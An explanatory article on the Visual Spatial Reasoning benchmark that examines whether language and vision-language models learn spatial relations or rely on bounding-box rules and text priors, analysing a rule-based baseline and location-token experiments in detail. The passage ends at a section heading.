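# Testing whether spatial reasoning scores reflect learned relations or simple rules

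## Spatial-relation benchmarks and the two ways to score well on them

A spatial relation is how one object is positioned relative to another, such as "left of", "inside" or "behind". Researchers test whether AI models have learned such relations using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and score each model by the percentage it gets right. Most of the models tested are vision-language models, which take both an image and text as input. One standard benchmark, Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), consists of photographs with captions that people have labelled true or false. A model may score well on VSR because it has learned what the relation words mean, or because it relies on a simpler rule that gives the right answer often enough.

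In one item, a photograph shows a bench and a potted plant, and the model has to say whether the caption "The potted plant is at the right side of the bench" is true or false.

One way to answer is to know what the relation means. A person finds the bench and the plant, sees which way the bench faces, and checks which side of it the plant is on.

Another way to score well uses only the objects' positions in the flat picture. Each object is given a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that encloses it. If a box runs from x₀ on the left to x₁ on the right, its horizontal centre is at (x₀ + x₁)/2. A simple rule then counts "A is at the right side of B" as true if A's centre has the larger x, and false otherwise. For example, if the plant's box runs from 40 to 120 pixels from the left edge and the bench's box from 150 to 600, their centres are at 80 and 375, so the rule marks "the plant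 is at the right side of the bench" as false. This takes only a few lines of code, which contain no information about benches or what it means for an object to have a right side.

A model can also answer from the caption alone, without using the picture. Potted plants often stand beside benches, so "true" is a fair guess for a caption that puts a plant beside a bench, and "false" is a fair guess for one that puts a book above a bus. The text prior is what can be guessed about the answer from the words alone.

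The box rule fails on this item. The plant is to the left of the bench from the viewer's perspective, but to the right for someone sitting on the bench. In VSR, a caption is labeled "true" if it holds from either viewpoint, as this one does. On many other items the rule and the label agree, so we can't tell from a correct answer which method produced it. The box rule and the text prior are both shortcuts, meaning patterns that give right answers on a benchmark without the ability it is meant to measure.

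How well a shortcut works depends on the relation. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested both kinds of shortcut on 1,224 VSR items about left and right. They combined an object detector, which finds objects in an image and returns their names and boxes, with a rule that compares the centres of the boxes. This method abstained when it could not find the objects and was right on 77.5% of the remaining items. A guesser that had only the text was right on 50.1%, no better than chance.

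### The VSR dataset

The text-only guesser does poorly partly by design. To build the dataset in *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022) started from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked and named the objects. They took pairs of photographs that both contain the same two kinds of object, such as a cat and a sofa. An annotator looked at both photographs and completed a simple sentence about the two objects with a relation phrase that made it true of one photograph and false of the other. Each caption therefore appears with both a "true" and a "false" label, and someone who sees only the caption cannot tell which label applies. At least three other people then checked each item.

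The final version of the dataset has 10,972 items and 66 relations. The relations fall into seven categories. Azkune, Salaberria and Agirre (2024), in *Grounding Spatial Relations in Text-Only Language Models*, worked from the figures of the first release, which had 10,119 items and 65 relations, and they count as follows:

| Category | Relations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Topological | 18 | inside |
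| Projective | 12 | left of |
| Directional | 11 | into |
| Adjacency | 10 | at the edge of |
| Proximity | 5 | close to |
| Orientation | 4 | facing away from |
| Unallocated | 5 | next to |

The box rule works for only some of these relations. The positions of two boxes determine "left of" fairly well from the viewer's perspective. They can't determine "facing away from", because a box doesn't show which way an object faces, or "close to", because two boxes can touch in the picture while one object is fifty metres behind the other. *CREG* (2026), a study of how vision-language models handle direction, points out that VSR also doesn't include its own boxes. Testing a box rule on it therefore requires matching the caption's objects to COCO's annotations or running a detector.

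Liu, Emerson and Collier split the data in two ways. The random split assigns items to training, development and test sets by chance, and its test set has 2,195 items. A model trained on this split will meet familiar objects in the test and may benefit from having seen that cats are often on sofas. In the second split, which they call the zero-shot split, no kind of object in the test set occurs in the training set, so a model has to apply the relation to objects it never saw in training. This split is smaller because every item that mixes training and test objects has to be removed, and its original test set has only 616 items. Later work does not always use the same test set. *Spectral-Progressive Thought Flow for Lightweight Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports 1,222 items for its unseen-object test.

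### What the scores have been

A percentage on a true/false test means little without the chance level, which is the score a method with no ability would get. For VSR the chance level is roughly 50%, but the labels are slightly unbalanced. *CREG* reports that 5,621 of the 10,972 captions are true, as are 1,181 of the 2,195 in the random split's test set. A program that always answers "true" therefore gets 53.8% on that test set. The human ceiling is 95.4%, the rate at which people agreed with the labels on a sample of 500 items.

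The models that researchers tested on VSR in 2022 and 2023 scored between these two marks, closer to the lower one. Liu, Emerson and Collier report 70.1% for LXMERT, 69.3% for ViLT and 56.0% for CLIP on the random split. All three are vision-language models, but they process the image differently. LXMERT takes in the regions that an object detector finds, along with the coordinates of each region's box. ViLT cuts the image into patches and attaches a code to each for its place in the grid. CLIP compresses the whole image into a single list of numbers and compares that with a similar list for the caption.

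CLIP scores barely above the always-true program, and Mostajabdaveh and Zhou help explain why. They trained a simple classifier to read left and right off the compressed list from each of ten CLIP-type encoders. On VSR, it was right 47.5% to 52.7% of the time, depending on the encoder. It seems that on cluttered photographs, this kind of classifier can no longer recover which object is on which side after the compression. LXMERT had the best score in those early tests, but its input already contained everything the box rule needs, so it may have scored well by using a simple rule. Azkune and colleagues also list VisualBERT, which receives no position information, at 57.4%. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove anything, but it is consistent with the suspicion that much of the gap between the high fifties and 70% comes from having position information.

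Newer results are mostly higher and harder to compare. In *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on 1,249 items from the test split, covering nine types of relation. They took as each model's answer whichever of "yes" and "no" it rated as more probable. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) let five models write out their answers and varied the prompt. One prompt asked for the visible evidence before the answer. Another, called "verify", told the model to identify the two objects and their layout, check only what is relevant to the relation, and then commit to an answer.

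| Model | VSR items | Standard prompt (%) | Best other prompt (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100 | 44.0 | 87.0 | Dai and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 66.0 | 77.0 | Dai and colleagues |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 100 | 73.0 | 71.0 | Dai and colleagues |
| GLM-4.6V | 100 | 79.0 | none | Dai and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100 | 76.0 | 85.0 | Dai and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 400 | 78.5 | 84.0 | Dai and colleagues |
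| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1,249 | 79.4 | none | Liu and colleagues |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 1,249 | 69.9 | none | Liu and colleagues |
| Ministral-3-14B | 1,249 | 64.5 | none | Liu and colleagues |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1,249 | 58.7 | none | Liu and colleagues |

Gemini scored 44% with the standard prompt, no better than a coin flip, and 87% with the "verify" prompt. The 95% confidence intervals are 34.7% to 53.8% and 79.0% to 92.2%, so sampling error does not explain the difference. A longer instruction does not teach a model what "behind" means, so Gemini presumably had the same spatial ability under both prompts. Its low score with the standard prompt must therefore be due in good part to how it handled the form of the question.

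The other rows need more caution, because Gemini's is the only change among the study's VSR results whose intervals do not overlap. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, since the prompts ran on the same items, but Dai and colleagues did not establish one for the VSR scores. Results from only 100 items can also easily mislead. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-72B for the visible evidence first raised its score from 76% to 85% on the 100-item set but left it at 78.5% on the 400-item set. Its 84% on the larger set came from a different method, which used prompts that Dai and colleagues wrote for particular relations.

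So VSR has no single current score. The best figures here are between 84% and 87%, about ten points below the human ceiling, and they come from small samples and favourable prompts. The models are also small or no longer new, so it is unclear how the strongest systems of late 2026 would do. The question of shortcuts remains regardless, because a model at 87% may still get a large part of its score from box positions, and a better prompt may simply help it use them.

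### Fixed rules as a control

A baseline is a simple method that researchers score on the same benchmark items as a model, for comparison. A rule-based baseline is a program with no learned parts that answers the items by fixed geometric rules, such as comparing box centres. It can serve as a control because it lacks what is being tested for, which here is learned spatial relations. A model could match the baseline's score without having learned more than those rules.

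On some benchmarks, simple rules already score close to the maximum. What's Up is a set of clean photographs in which the same two objects appear in different arrangements, with one on, under, left of or right of the other. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's detector and box rule was right on 99.0% of them. A model that also scored 99% might understand left and right perfectly or might only compare two numbers, and we couldn't tell which from the score. The same method gets 77.5% on VSR's left and right items, which leaves more room for a model to outperform it.

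Azkune and colleagues had particular reason to use this control. Their model's input is a list of object names and box coordinates instead of the photograph, and before using it on VSR, they had trained it on questions and answers generated from boxes by geometric rules. The model might have learned only those rules, so they applied the rules directly to VSR's test items. The rules gave an answer for about a quarter of the items and were right on 60.7% of those, while their best model was right on 74.5% of all items. They concluded that the models had learned more than the rules contain.

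The two possible results of this comparison don't support equally strong conclusions. If the rules had scored as well as the model on the same items, the model's score would not be evidence that it had learned anything beyond the rules. That wouldn't show that the model uses the rules, since it could have learned the relations and lost points for other reasons, but showing that it had learned more would require a different test.

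If the model instead does better than the rules, as here, the only direct conclusion is that those particular rules, applied to those particular boxes, do not account for its score. The model may have learned the relations, but it may instead have found regularities in the captions that a geometric program ignores. The rules may also have been poor, which would make any model look good by comparison. The box-centre method got 77.5% on left and right, and although that figure comes from other items and another detector, it suggests that geometry can do better than 60.7%. The difference between the two scores is also meaningful only if they cover the same items, and here the rules' 60.7% covers a quarter of the items while the model's 74.5% covers all of them. If the model has learned more than the rules, its advantage should also appear on relations such as "facing away from", for which nobody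 can write a box rule.

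## The learned model under test: a language model that reads object positions as text

Azkune and colleagues compared the rules with a language model whose whole input is a few lines of text. This makes it easier to study than a vision-language model, where a researcher can't readily tell what in the image led to an answer. The language model's only information about where objects are comes from bounding boxes, which a geometric rule also uses.

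### From photograph to text

The model reads a list of objects produced by an object detector called VinVL. For each object it finds, VinVL returns a name, a box and some attributes, such as colour or material. It recognises 1,848 kinds of object, against the 80 in COCO's own annotations, so where COCO has only "person", VinVL may return "woman", "man", "boy" or "girl". But *VinVL* (2021), the paper that introduced the detector, describes its boxes as less well placed than COCO's hand-made ones. Its names don't always match COCO's either. The labels used in the last stage of its training include every COCO object name except "potted plant", so the plant beside the bench would probably be listed under another name, such as "plant".

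The next step turns each box into four whole numbers. Azkune and colleagues divide the picture into a grid of 32 by 32 cells, numbered from 0 to 31 in each direction from the top left. They then find the cells that contain the box's top-left and bottom-right corners. In a picture of width W and height H, a corner at (x, y) falls in the cell (32x/W, 32y/H), with both numbers rounded down. These four numbers are the object's location tokens, and the object's name follows them.

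Suppose the photograph of the bench is 640 pixels wide and 480 high, so each cell covers 20 by 15 pixels. The plant's box runs from 40 to 120 pixels across and, say, from 200 to 330 down, so its numbers are 2, 13, 6 and 22. If the bench's box runs from 150 to 600 across and from 180 to 420 down, its numbers are 7, 12, 30 and 28. The description of these two objects is "2 13 6 22 plant 7 12 30 28 bench". Real descriptions are longer, and one published example lists 44 objects.

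The location tokens are ordinary numbers already in the language model's vocabulary. The model also encodes word order, so it can learn that the four numbers before "bench" belong to the bench. But it has to learn from examples that the first number is a horizontal position and that a larger one means further to the right.

The conversion loses much of the picture. The grid rounds positions to about 3% of the picture's width or height, and the description omits depth and which way objects face. Recent work still uses the basic idea, but with finer scales. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) instructs a vision-language model to write the boxes of important objects into its reasoning as numbers from 0 to 1000.

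The caption and the description then go into the language model together. Azkune and colleagues used two families of model, BERT and T5, both already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. BERT converts each piece of its input into a list of numbers. A small added network takes the list for a marker at the start of the input, transforms it into a new list h, and computes σ(w·h + b), where w and b are learned weights and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result is the estimated probability that the caption is true. T5 produces text, so it needs no added network. It answers "yes" or "no", depending on which has the higher probability.

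### Generating the training questions

Salaberria Saizar (2024), in *Integrating Outside Knowledge and Spatial Reasoning in Vision-and-language Models*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, counts 7,083 training items in the VSR release they used. That is a small number from which to learn both what the location tokens mean and how they bear on 65 relations. Azkune and colleagues therefore built a much larger set of practice questions, the Synthetic Spatial Training Dataset (SSTD). Its questions cover 23 relations of three types:

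| Type | Number | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Position of one object in the picture | 9 | top left, top, top right, left, center, right, bottom left, bottom, bottom right |
| Size of two objects compared | 6 | wider, narrower, taller, shorter, larger, smaller |
| Position of two objects compared | 8 | left of, right of, above, below, inside, surrounding, overlapping, separated |

To make a question, a program takes a COCO photograph and the objects that VinVL found in it. If there are at least two objects, it picks a two-object relation with 70% probability and a one-object relation with 30%. It draws the objects at random and also chooses "yes" or "no" at random as the answer, which keeps the two answers balanced. It applies geometric rules to the objects' boxes to determine which relations hold, then fills in a template to get a question with the chosen answer. Finally, it writes the description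 of the scene and discards the photograph.

One of the resulting questions is "Is man right of horse?" The description places the horse at 0, 3, 16, 29 and the man at 14, 7, 26, 31. The horse's horizontal centre is 8 and the man's is 20, so the answer is "yes".

The answers fit the boxes even when the detector is wrong. If VinVL mistakes a cow for a horse, the question and the description both contain "horse", and the comparison of the boxes still holds. Because the answers come from the boxes, Azkune and colleagues limited SSTD to relations that can be determined unambiguously from them, which excludes "close to". They did not adapt the relations to VSR.

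Writing the rules and templates took about five hours. The program can produce as many questions as needed, and during training it made a new random question from each of about 80,000 photographs on every pass through the data. Azkune and colleagues excluded photographs that appear in VSR's development and test sets, so that the model would not train on scenes used in the later test. After training on SSTD, the model was trained again on VSR's own human-labelled training items.

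### Four versions of one model

This design has two new parts, the location tokens and the SSTD training. To find out what each contributes, Azkune and colleagues tested BERT-base, a version of BERT with 110 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), with both parts, with each one alone, and with neither. Versions without location tokens still received the names of the detected objects. The researchers trained all four versions on VSR's training items before the test. The scores are percentages of correct answers on the VSR test set, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

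| Training before VSR | Without location tokens | With location tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.11 ± 0.88 | 61.60 ± 0.92 |
| SSTD | 61.83 ± 0.28 | 73.69 ± 0.88 |

The first row shows that location tokens do not help a model that has only VSR to learn from. The input contained all the information a box rule needs, yet the score did not rise, so access to positions alone does not explain a good score.

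Akasaka and Han (2026), in *When More Is Less*, found a related problem in three newer vision-language models. They added spatial information to the models' prompts without further training. Information in words, such as which object is to the left, helped more than the same information in numbers. Raw values for depth and orientation made most of the models worse, by up to 9.2%. The set-up differs because these models also saw the image, but they too could not simply use numbers they had not learned to interpret.

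In the first column, the model without location tokens scored 61.83% with SSTD training, no better than without it. That model also got the extra training, the practice with questions about space, and the chance to learn which objects are usually larger or higher up than others, so these advantages of SSTD don't explain the high score in the last cell.

Only the version with both location tokens and SSTD training improved. It scored about 12 points higher than each of the others, which is roughly 240 of the 2,024 test items and far more than the variation between runs. The model must therefore be using the positions, and it must have learned to do so from SSTD. The text prior can't explain the 12-point difference, because the version without location tokens had the same captions and practice questions.

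### The 62% without positions

The text prior may account for much of the rest. A model with no information about where the objects are should do little better than a program that always answers "true", but BERT-base got about 62%. It also did better than VisualBERT and CLIP, which receive the image.

This could have two sources. Some captions may be more likely to be true than others, despite VSR's paired design. The list of detected objects may also provide clues, since it shows what else is in the scene. The experiment can't separate the two because no version of the model received the caption alone.

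In either case, a large part of the final score does not depend on positions. BERT-base's 73.69% is about 24 points above chance, and a model without location tokens already gets half of those points. BERT-base could therefore beat the rules, which use only the boxes, without being any better at geometry.

### How well the model learned SSTD

Azkune and colleagues also tested BERT-base on 40,504 SSTD questions made from photographs it had not trained on. It answered 94.49% correctly with location tokens and 76.96% without them.

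The lower figure is surprisingly high, since "yes" and "no" are equally common and guessing would score 50%. Salaberria Saizar takes it as a sign that the generated data contain biases a model can learn. The answers are balanced overall, but not necessarily for each pair of objects. For example, a building is usually larger than a bottle, and the sky is usually at the top of the picture. Such regularities seem to have added about 27 points on SSTD and nothing on VSR, where the same training left the score at 62%. VSR's paired design probably helps here, since knowing what is usually true isn't enough to tell which of two photographs a caption fits.

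The higher figure means the model gives the same answer as the rules on nearly 19 out of 20 new questions. Some of its errors may be unavoidable. The rules work from the exact boxes while the model gets only grid cells, so it can't always resolve close cases. And if there are two men in a picture, the question "Is man right of horse?" doesn't specify which man.

### Larger models

Azkune and colleagues then trained larger models in the same way, with location tokens and SSTD:

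| Model | Parameters | VSR score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 73.69 ± 0.88 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 73.09 ± 0.59 |
| BERT-large | 336 million | 74.44 ± 0.73 |
| T5-large | 770 million | 74.49 ± 0.36 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 74.52 ± 0.25 |

All of these beat LXMERT, the best vision-language model in the comparison, though newer vision-language models have since scored higher. The more lasting finding is that model size helped little. T5-3B has about 27 times as many parameters as BERT-base but scored less than one point higher, and Salaberria Saizar notes that its lead over BERT-large is not statistically significant.

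The comparison of model sizes was rough, because Azkune and colleagues did not search for the best training settings for any model and trained T5-3B on SSTD for 20,000 steps, compared with 88,000 for the smaller T5 models. Still, one would expect a plateau if the description, rather than the model, limits the score. Adding VinVL's attributes to the description didn't help either, with BERT-base scoring 74.14%, which is within the normal variation between runs. However, these attributes don't include depth or orientation.

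### Why the rules are the obvious suspect

The four versions of BERT-base show that the model uses positions, but not how it uses them. Positions helped only after the model was trained on questions whose answers all came from geometric rules, and it learned to reproduce those answers almost perfectly. The simplest explanation for the 12 extra points is therefore that it learned the rules themselves. It would then only have needed to learn from VSR which rule goes with which phrase, such as "below" with "beneath" or "right of" with "at the right side of".

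All four scores are consistent with this explanation. Azkune and colleagues found gains on some relations that SSTD doesn't cover, such as "behind", but a model could get some of those items right by comparing box sizes. This is why Azkune and colleagues also ran SSTD's rules on the VSR test items without the language model.

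## Building the rule-based baseline and counting what it can solve

To answer VSR items with SSTD's rules, a program also needs a list that links VSR's phrases to the rules and a way to find the boxes of the two objects named in a caption. Some items can't be answered because their phrase matches no rule, and others because the program can't find both boxes.

### The rules as formulas

Azkune and colleagues scale every picture so that its coordinates run from 0 to 1 in both directions, starting at the top left. In a question such as "Is man right of horse?", the man is A and the horse is B. The left and right edges of A's box are at x₀(A) and x₁(A), and its top and bottom edges are at y₀(A) and y₁(A). B's box uses the same notation.

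The size rules use a box's width w = x₁ − x₀, its height h = y₁ − y₀, and its area w × h.

The direction rules use the angle θ of the line from B's centre to A's centre. If A's centre lies a distance dx to the right of B's and a distance dy below it, then θ = atan2(dy, dx), which ranges from −180° to 180°. An angle of 0° points right, 90° points down (because y increases downwards) and −90° points up. The rules divide the circle into four 90° wedges, one for each direction.

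The rules for overlap use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = shared area / (area of A + area of B − shared area)

It is 0 when the boxes share no area and 1 when they coincide. The rules for two objects are then as follows:

| Relation | Condition |
|---|---|
| A is inside B, and B is surrounding A | x₀(A) ≥ x₀(B), x₁(A) ≤ x₁(B), y₀(A) ≥ y₀(B) and y₁(A) ≤ y₁(B) |
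| A is right of B | θ between −45° and 45° |
| A is below B | θ between 45° and 135° |
| A is left of B | θ above 135° or below −135° |
| A is above B | θ between −135° and −45° |
| A and B are separated | IoU = 0 |
| A and B are overlapping | IoU > 0 |
| A is wider (narrower) than B | w(A) greater (less) than w(B) |
| A is taller (shorter) than B | h(A) greater (less) than h(B) |
| A is larger (smaller) than B | area of A greater (less) than area of B |

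The paper's appendix gives the interval for "left of" as −135° to 135°. This must be a misprint, because that interval covers the other three wedges. The table gives the remaining 90° instead.

Exactly one of the four directions holds for any pair of boxes, except for ties on a boundary. This makes "right of" stricter here than in the simple rule for the bench and the plant, which only compared the x-coordinates of their centres. Suppose a kite is 3 grid cells to the right of a child and 12 cells above. The kite is right of the child under the simple rule, but under the wedge rule θ is about −76°, so the kite counts only as above the child.

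Scaling the picture to a square also changes the wedges. In a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, a line at 45° in the scaled coordinates is at about 37° to the horizontal in the original picture. The wedges for left and right therefore shrink to about 74° each, and those for above and below grow to about 106°. In a portrait photograph, the effect is reversed.

The overlap rules only test whether IoU is zero, so dividing by the union doesn't affect the answer. Two boxes that share a sliver count as overlapping just as much as two that nearly coincide. Overlapping boxes can also satisfy other relations. If A is inside B, the boxes overlap, and A's centre normally still lies in one of the four directions from B's.

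The remaining nine rules place a single object in the picture. The program first checks whether the object's box fits entirely within one of the four quarters, such as the top left. If not, it checks the top, bottom, left and right halves. An object that fits in none of these counts as "center", so this label includes anything large enough to cross both midlines.

### The man and the horse

The grid numbers (0, 3, 16, 29 for the horse and 14, 7, 26, 31 for the man) are accurate enough to check the rules' answers by hand.

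The horse's centre is at ((0 + 16)/2, (3 + 29)/2) = (8, 16), and the man's is at ((14 + 26)/2, (7 + 31)/2) = (20, 19). The man's centre is 12 cells to the right of the horse's and 3 cells below it, so θ = atan2(3, 12), or about 14°, which is well within the wedge for "right of". The answer to "Is man right of horse?" is therefore "yes", and the answer to "Is man below horse?" would be "no", although the man's centre is slightly lower.

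The boxes overlap in columns 14 to 16 and rows 7 to 29, an area of 2 × 22 = 44, and neither is inside the other. The horse's box has an area of 16 × 26 = 416 and the man's 12 × 24 = 288, so together they cover 416 + 288 − 44 = 660. The IoU is 44/660, or about 0.07.

The horse is also wider, taller and larger than the man in the picture. Both count as "center" because their boxes cross the vertical midline, at 16, and the horizontal midline. The horse's box covers most of the left half, but it doesn't count as "left" because it extends into the first column past the vertical midline.

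### Linking VSR's phrases to the rules

VSR's captions don't use SSTD's vocabulary, so Azkune and colleagues matched the two by hand. Of VSR's 65 relations, 17 have a counterpart:

| SSTD rule | VSR relations |
|---|---|
| right of | right of, at the right side of |
| left of | left of, at the left side of |
| above | above, over, on top of |
| below | below, under, beneath |
| inside | inside, within, into |
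| surrounding | surrounding, around, contains |
| separated | outside |

Only seven of SSTD's 23 rules appear here. VSR's captions always relate two objects, so the nine rules about one object's place in the picture don't apply. The six size comparisons and "overlapping" match no VSR relation.

The 17 relations with rules include 8 of VSR's 12 projective relations, 5 of its 18 topological ones, 2 of its 10 adjacency ones and 2 of its 11 directional ones. None of its orientation or proximity relations has a rule.

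Some of the pairings are close to synonyms, such as "beneath" and "below", but others are approximations. "On top of" usually implies contact, which the rule for "above" doesn't check, and "into" suggests movement, which a single box can't show.

Another researcher could reasonably have made a longer list. This one applies the rule for "inside" to "within" and "into" but not to "in", and it has a rule for "on top of" but none for "on". Azkune and colleagues observe that objects whose boxes don't overlap are generally detached from each other, yet the list leaves out VSR's relation for detached objects. A rule could also decide some items for "touching", the most frequent relation in the test set. Objects are very unlikely to touch if there is a clear gap between their boxes, so the program could answer "false" in those cases and abstain in the others.

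Adding rules for depth would have a larger effect. "Behind" occurs in 136 test items and "in front of" in 116. A rough rule for these two relations, based for example on the sizes of the boxes, would raise the share of items with a rule by about 12 percentage points. Azkune and colleagues had a good reason to include only relations that boxes settle without ambiguity, but the share of VSR items their baseline covers depends partly on that decision.

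### What the program does with a caption

For each test item the program goes through these steps:

1. It reads the item's relation from VSR's annotations and looks it up in the list. If the relation has no rule, it answers at random, with a 50% chance each of "true" and "false".
2. It extracts the two object names from the caption. VSR's captions all have nearly the same form, so simple text operations are enough.
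3. It looks for the same two names in VinVL's list of detected objects. If either is missing, it again answers at random.
4. It takes the two boxes, applies the rule, and answers "true" if the condition holds and "false" otherwise.

The caption "The person is ahead of the cow", one of the paper's examples from VSR, fails at the first step because "ahead of" has no rule. "The cat is inside the toilet" passes that step, and if VinVL has listed both a cat and a toilet, the program checks whether the cat's box lies within the toilet's. The caption about the potted plant and the bench also passes, because "at the right side of" has a rule. But if VinVL lists the potted plant only as "plant", the program finds no match and guesses true or false at random, even though the detector has drawn a box around the plant.

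Photographs often contain several objects with the same name. If a caption mentions a chair and VinVL lists four chairs, the program has to choose one of their boxes, and Azkune and colleagues don't specify how. So the rule may compare the wrong objects even when the program reaches the fourth step.

### The counts

Azkune and colleagues give every share in this table except the last, which follows from the 60.7% accuracy they report on the items the rules answered. The item counts are approximate because the shares are rounded.

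| Stage | Share of test items | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| All test items | 100% | 2,024 |
| The relation has a rule | about 38% | 770 |
| The program also finds both objects | 25% | 510 |
| The rule's answer is right | 15% | 310 |

An accuracy of 60.7% is low for rules about relations that boxes are supposed to determine, and problems with the boxes and labels may contribute as much as the geometry. With about 510 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 65%, so chance alone can't explain why the rules did better than a coin flip, but their true accuracy could be several points higher or lower.

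Azkune and colleagues also give an overall accuracy of 52.4%, which includes the coin tosses. This figure is easy to check. If the rules answer 25% of the items with 60.7% accuracy and coin tosses answer the other 75% with 50% accuracy, the expected result is

0.25 × 60.7 + 0.75 × 50 = 52.7%.

The reported figure is 0.3 points lower, or about six items. The two figures agree, because the number of correct answers from about 1,520 coin-toss guesses typically varies by about 19 between runs, or almost a full point of overall accuracy.

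### Relations with a rule, items a rule could decide, and items it did decide

Two pairs of numbers here are easy to confuse. The first is the 26% of relations (17 of 65) and the 25% of items that the rules answered. These measure different things, and their closeness is a coincidence. The second is the 38% of items that the rules could decide and the 25% that they did decide.

The paper's wording adds to the risk, because Azkune and colleagues call an item "solved" whenever a rule produces an answer, right or wrong. The rules "solved" 25% of the test set in this sense, but they answered about 15% of the full set correctly.

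The share of relations with a rule shows how much of VSR's range of meanings the baseline covers. This matters for claims about spatial relations in general, since a baseline that covers only left, right, above, below and containment can't be a control for "facing away from" or "close to". But the share counts every relation equally, however often it occurs. "Into" has a rule and appears in only six test items, while "behind" has none and appears in 136. Relations with a rule are on average more frequent than the others, which is why 26% of the relations account for 38% of the items. The share of items would be higher if any of the four most frequent relations ("touching", "behind", "on" and "in front of") had a rule.

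The baseline's coverage, the share of items with a rule, limits how much of a benchmark score the rules could explain. With 38% coverage, rules that were always right would answer 38% of all items correctly, and coin tosses would get half of the other 62%, for a total of 69%. With only 25% coverage, the total would be 62.5%. So the baseline as built could not have reached the best language model's 74.5% even with perfect rules, and we can't tell from its overall score whether the rules are good or bad.

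An overall accuracy of 52.4% would be expected either from perfect rules that decided about 5% of the items, with coin tosses for the rest, or from nearly useless rules that decided all of them. The coin tosses put the baseline on the same scale as the models, but they hide how many items the rules decided and how accurate the rules were on those items. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's box method, which abstained when the detector could not find the objects, avoids this problem if the number of abstentions is reported with the accuracy.

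The third count is of the items that the rules did decide, which are the sample behind the 60.7%. The sample's size affects how precise that figure is, and a model should be compared with the rules on these same items. An item enters the sample only if VinVL's names for both objects match the caption's, which is more likely for some objects than for others. For example, VinVL's narrower names for people don't match the "person" in VSR's captions. Items about people are therefore probably scarcer among the 25% than among the 38%, so the accuracy on the smaller group may not hold for the larger one.

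### Recovering the items lost in matching

The program loses about a third of the items with a rule, some 260 in all, because it can't match their objects. Salaberria Saizar attributes this loss to poor alignment between the objects in the captions and those in the scene descriptions. The matching doesn't have to be very bad to lose this many items, because the program has to find both objects. If each name independently had an 81% chance of a match, the program would lose about a third of the items (0.81 × 0.81 is about 0.66).

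A match can fail because VinVL used another name for the object or because it missed the object. A list of synonyms would fix only the first kind of failure. If the list counted "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" as "person" and "plant" as "potted plant", the program would have a box for many more captions. Azkune and colleagues don't report the two kinds of failure separately, so we don't know how many more. With synonyms, several boxes would also fit the same name more often. In a street scene with three men and two women, "person" would match five boxes instead of none, and the program would need a way to choose among them.

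The other remedy is to replace VinVL's boxes with the ones people drew for COCO. VSR's object names come from COCO, so they would match directly, and the rules could decide nearly all of the 38%. This would take little new code, since *SpatialLM*, the study's public code (Azkune, Salaberria and Agirre, 2023), lets users generate SSTD's questions from either COCO's annotations or a detector's output. Images with several people or chairs would still require a choice among them, but the boxes would be more accurate.

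Neither change would raise the overall score much. If the rules decided all 38% of the items and were still right on 60.7% of them, overall accuracy would be 0.38 × 60.7 + 0.62 × 50, or about 54.1%, which is less than two points above the reported figure. But the changes would give a larger and more representative sample for measuring the rules, and would test whether their accuracy stays near 61% when the boxes and names are right.

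Of the two remedies, a synonym list is better for comparing the rules with the language model, and COCO's boxes are better for finding out how good the rules are in themselves. Azkune and colleagues wanted a control for a model that takes VinVL's list as input, so the rules should work from the same list. COCO's boxes would give the rules better information than the model had. But the model has also learned from ordinary text that a man is a person, while the program treats "man" and "person" as unrelated strings. Part of the model's advantage over the whole test set therefore comes from vocabulary rather than spatial relations. A synonym list would remove much of that advantage without changing the source of the boxes.

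## How strong the rules are and why they fail

The rules could score only 60.7% because the flat picture doesn't contain the answers, in which case no geometric rule could do much better. But the rules could also be crude or the boxes inaccurate, and then a more careful program might match the language model without learning anything.

### Reference frames

The box rule failed on the potted plant because the caption was true from the bench's viewpoint (the intrinsic reference frame) but false from the viewer's (the relative frame). VSR labels a caption true if it holds in either frame, but a picture-plane rule, which uses positions or sizes in the flat image and ignores depth and orientation, covers only the relative frame.

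To find out how often this matters, Liu, Emerson and Collier went through all the true captions about left and right and noted the frame in which each one holds:

| Caption is true in | Captions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer's frame only | 518 | 84% |
| The object's own frame only | 68 | 11% |
| Both frames | 30 | 5% |
| Total | 616 | 100% |

These counts give an estimate of the best score a picture-plane rule could get. A rule that judged left and right from the viewer's perspective without error would be right on 518 + 30 = 548 of the 616 true captions, or 89%. It would also be right on every false caption, since those are false in both frames. On a set with equal numbers of true and false captions, its accuracy would be (89 + 100)/2, or about 94%.

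This figure is inferred from the published counts, assuming the labels are correct, and nobody has measured it. If 4.6% of the labels were wrong, the rate at which people disagreed with VSR's labels, the estimate would fall to about 90%. Either way, reference frames lower an ideal rule's score on left and right by only about 6 points, while the actual rules fall 39 points short of a perfect score. The reduction should be even smaller across all 17 relations, because the two frames seldom conflict about "above" or "inside".

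Reference frames matter somewhat more when a caption mentions a person. Of the 198 true captions that mention one, 16% are true only in the intrinsic frame, compared with 9% of the other true captions. By the same calculation, an ideal rule would score about 92% on captions with a person and 96% on the rest. The items that the rules decided probably include few captions about people, so frames should explain even less of the shortfall on those items.

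Liu, Emerson and Collier argue that left and right are hard for models because the intrinsic frame requires knowing which way an object faces. ViLT scored 54.2% when they trained and tested it on left and right alone, and 59.2% when they first trained it to predict which frame a caption used. But a model that judged left and right perfectly from the viewer's perspective would have scored about 94% without using the intrinsic frame at all, so most of ViLT's errors must have a simpler cause.

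### The edges of the wedges

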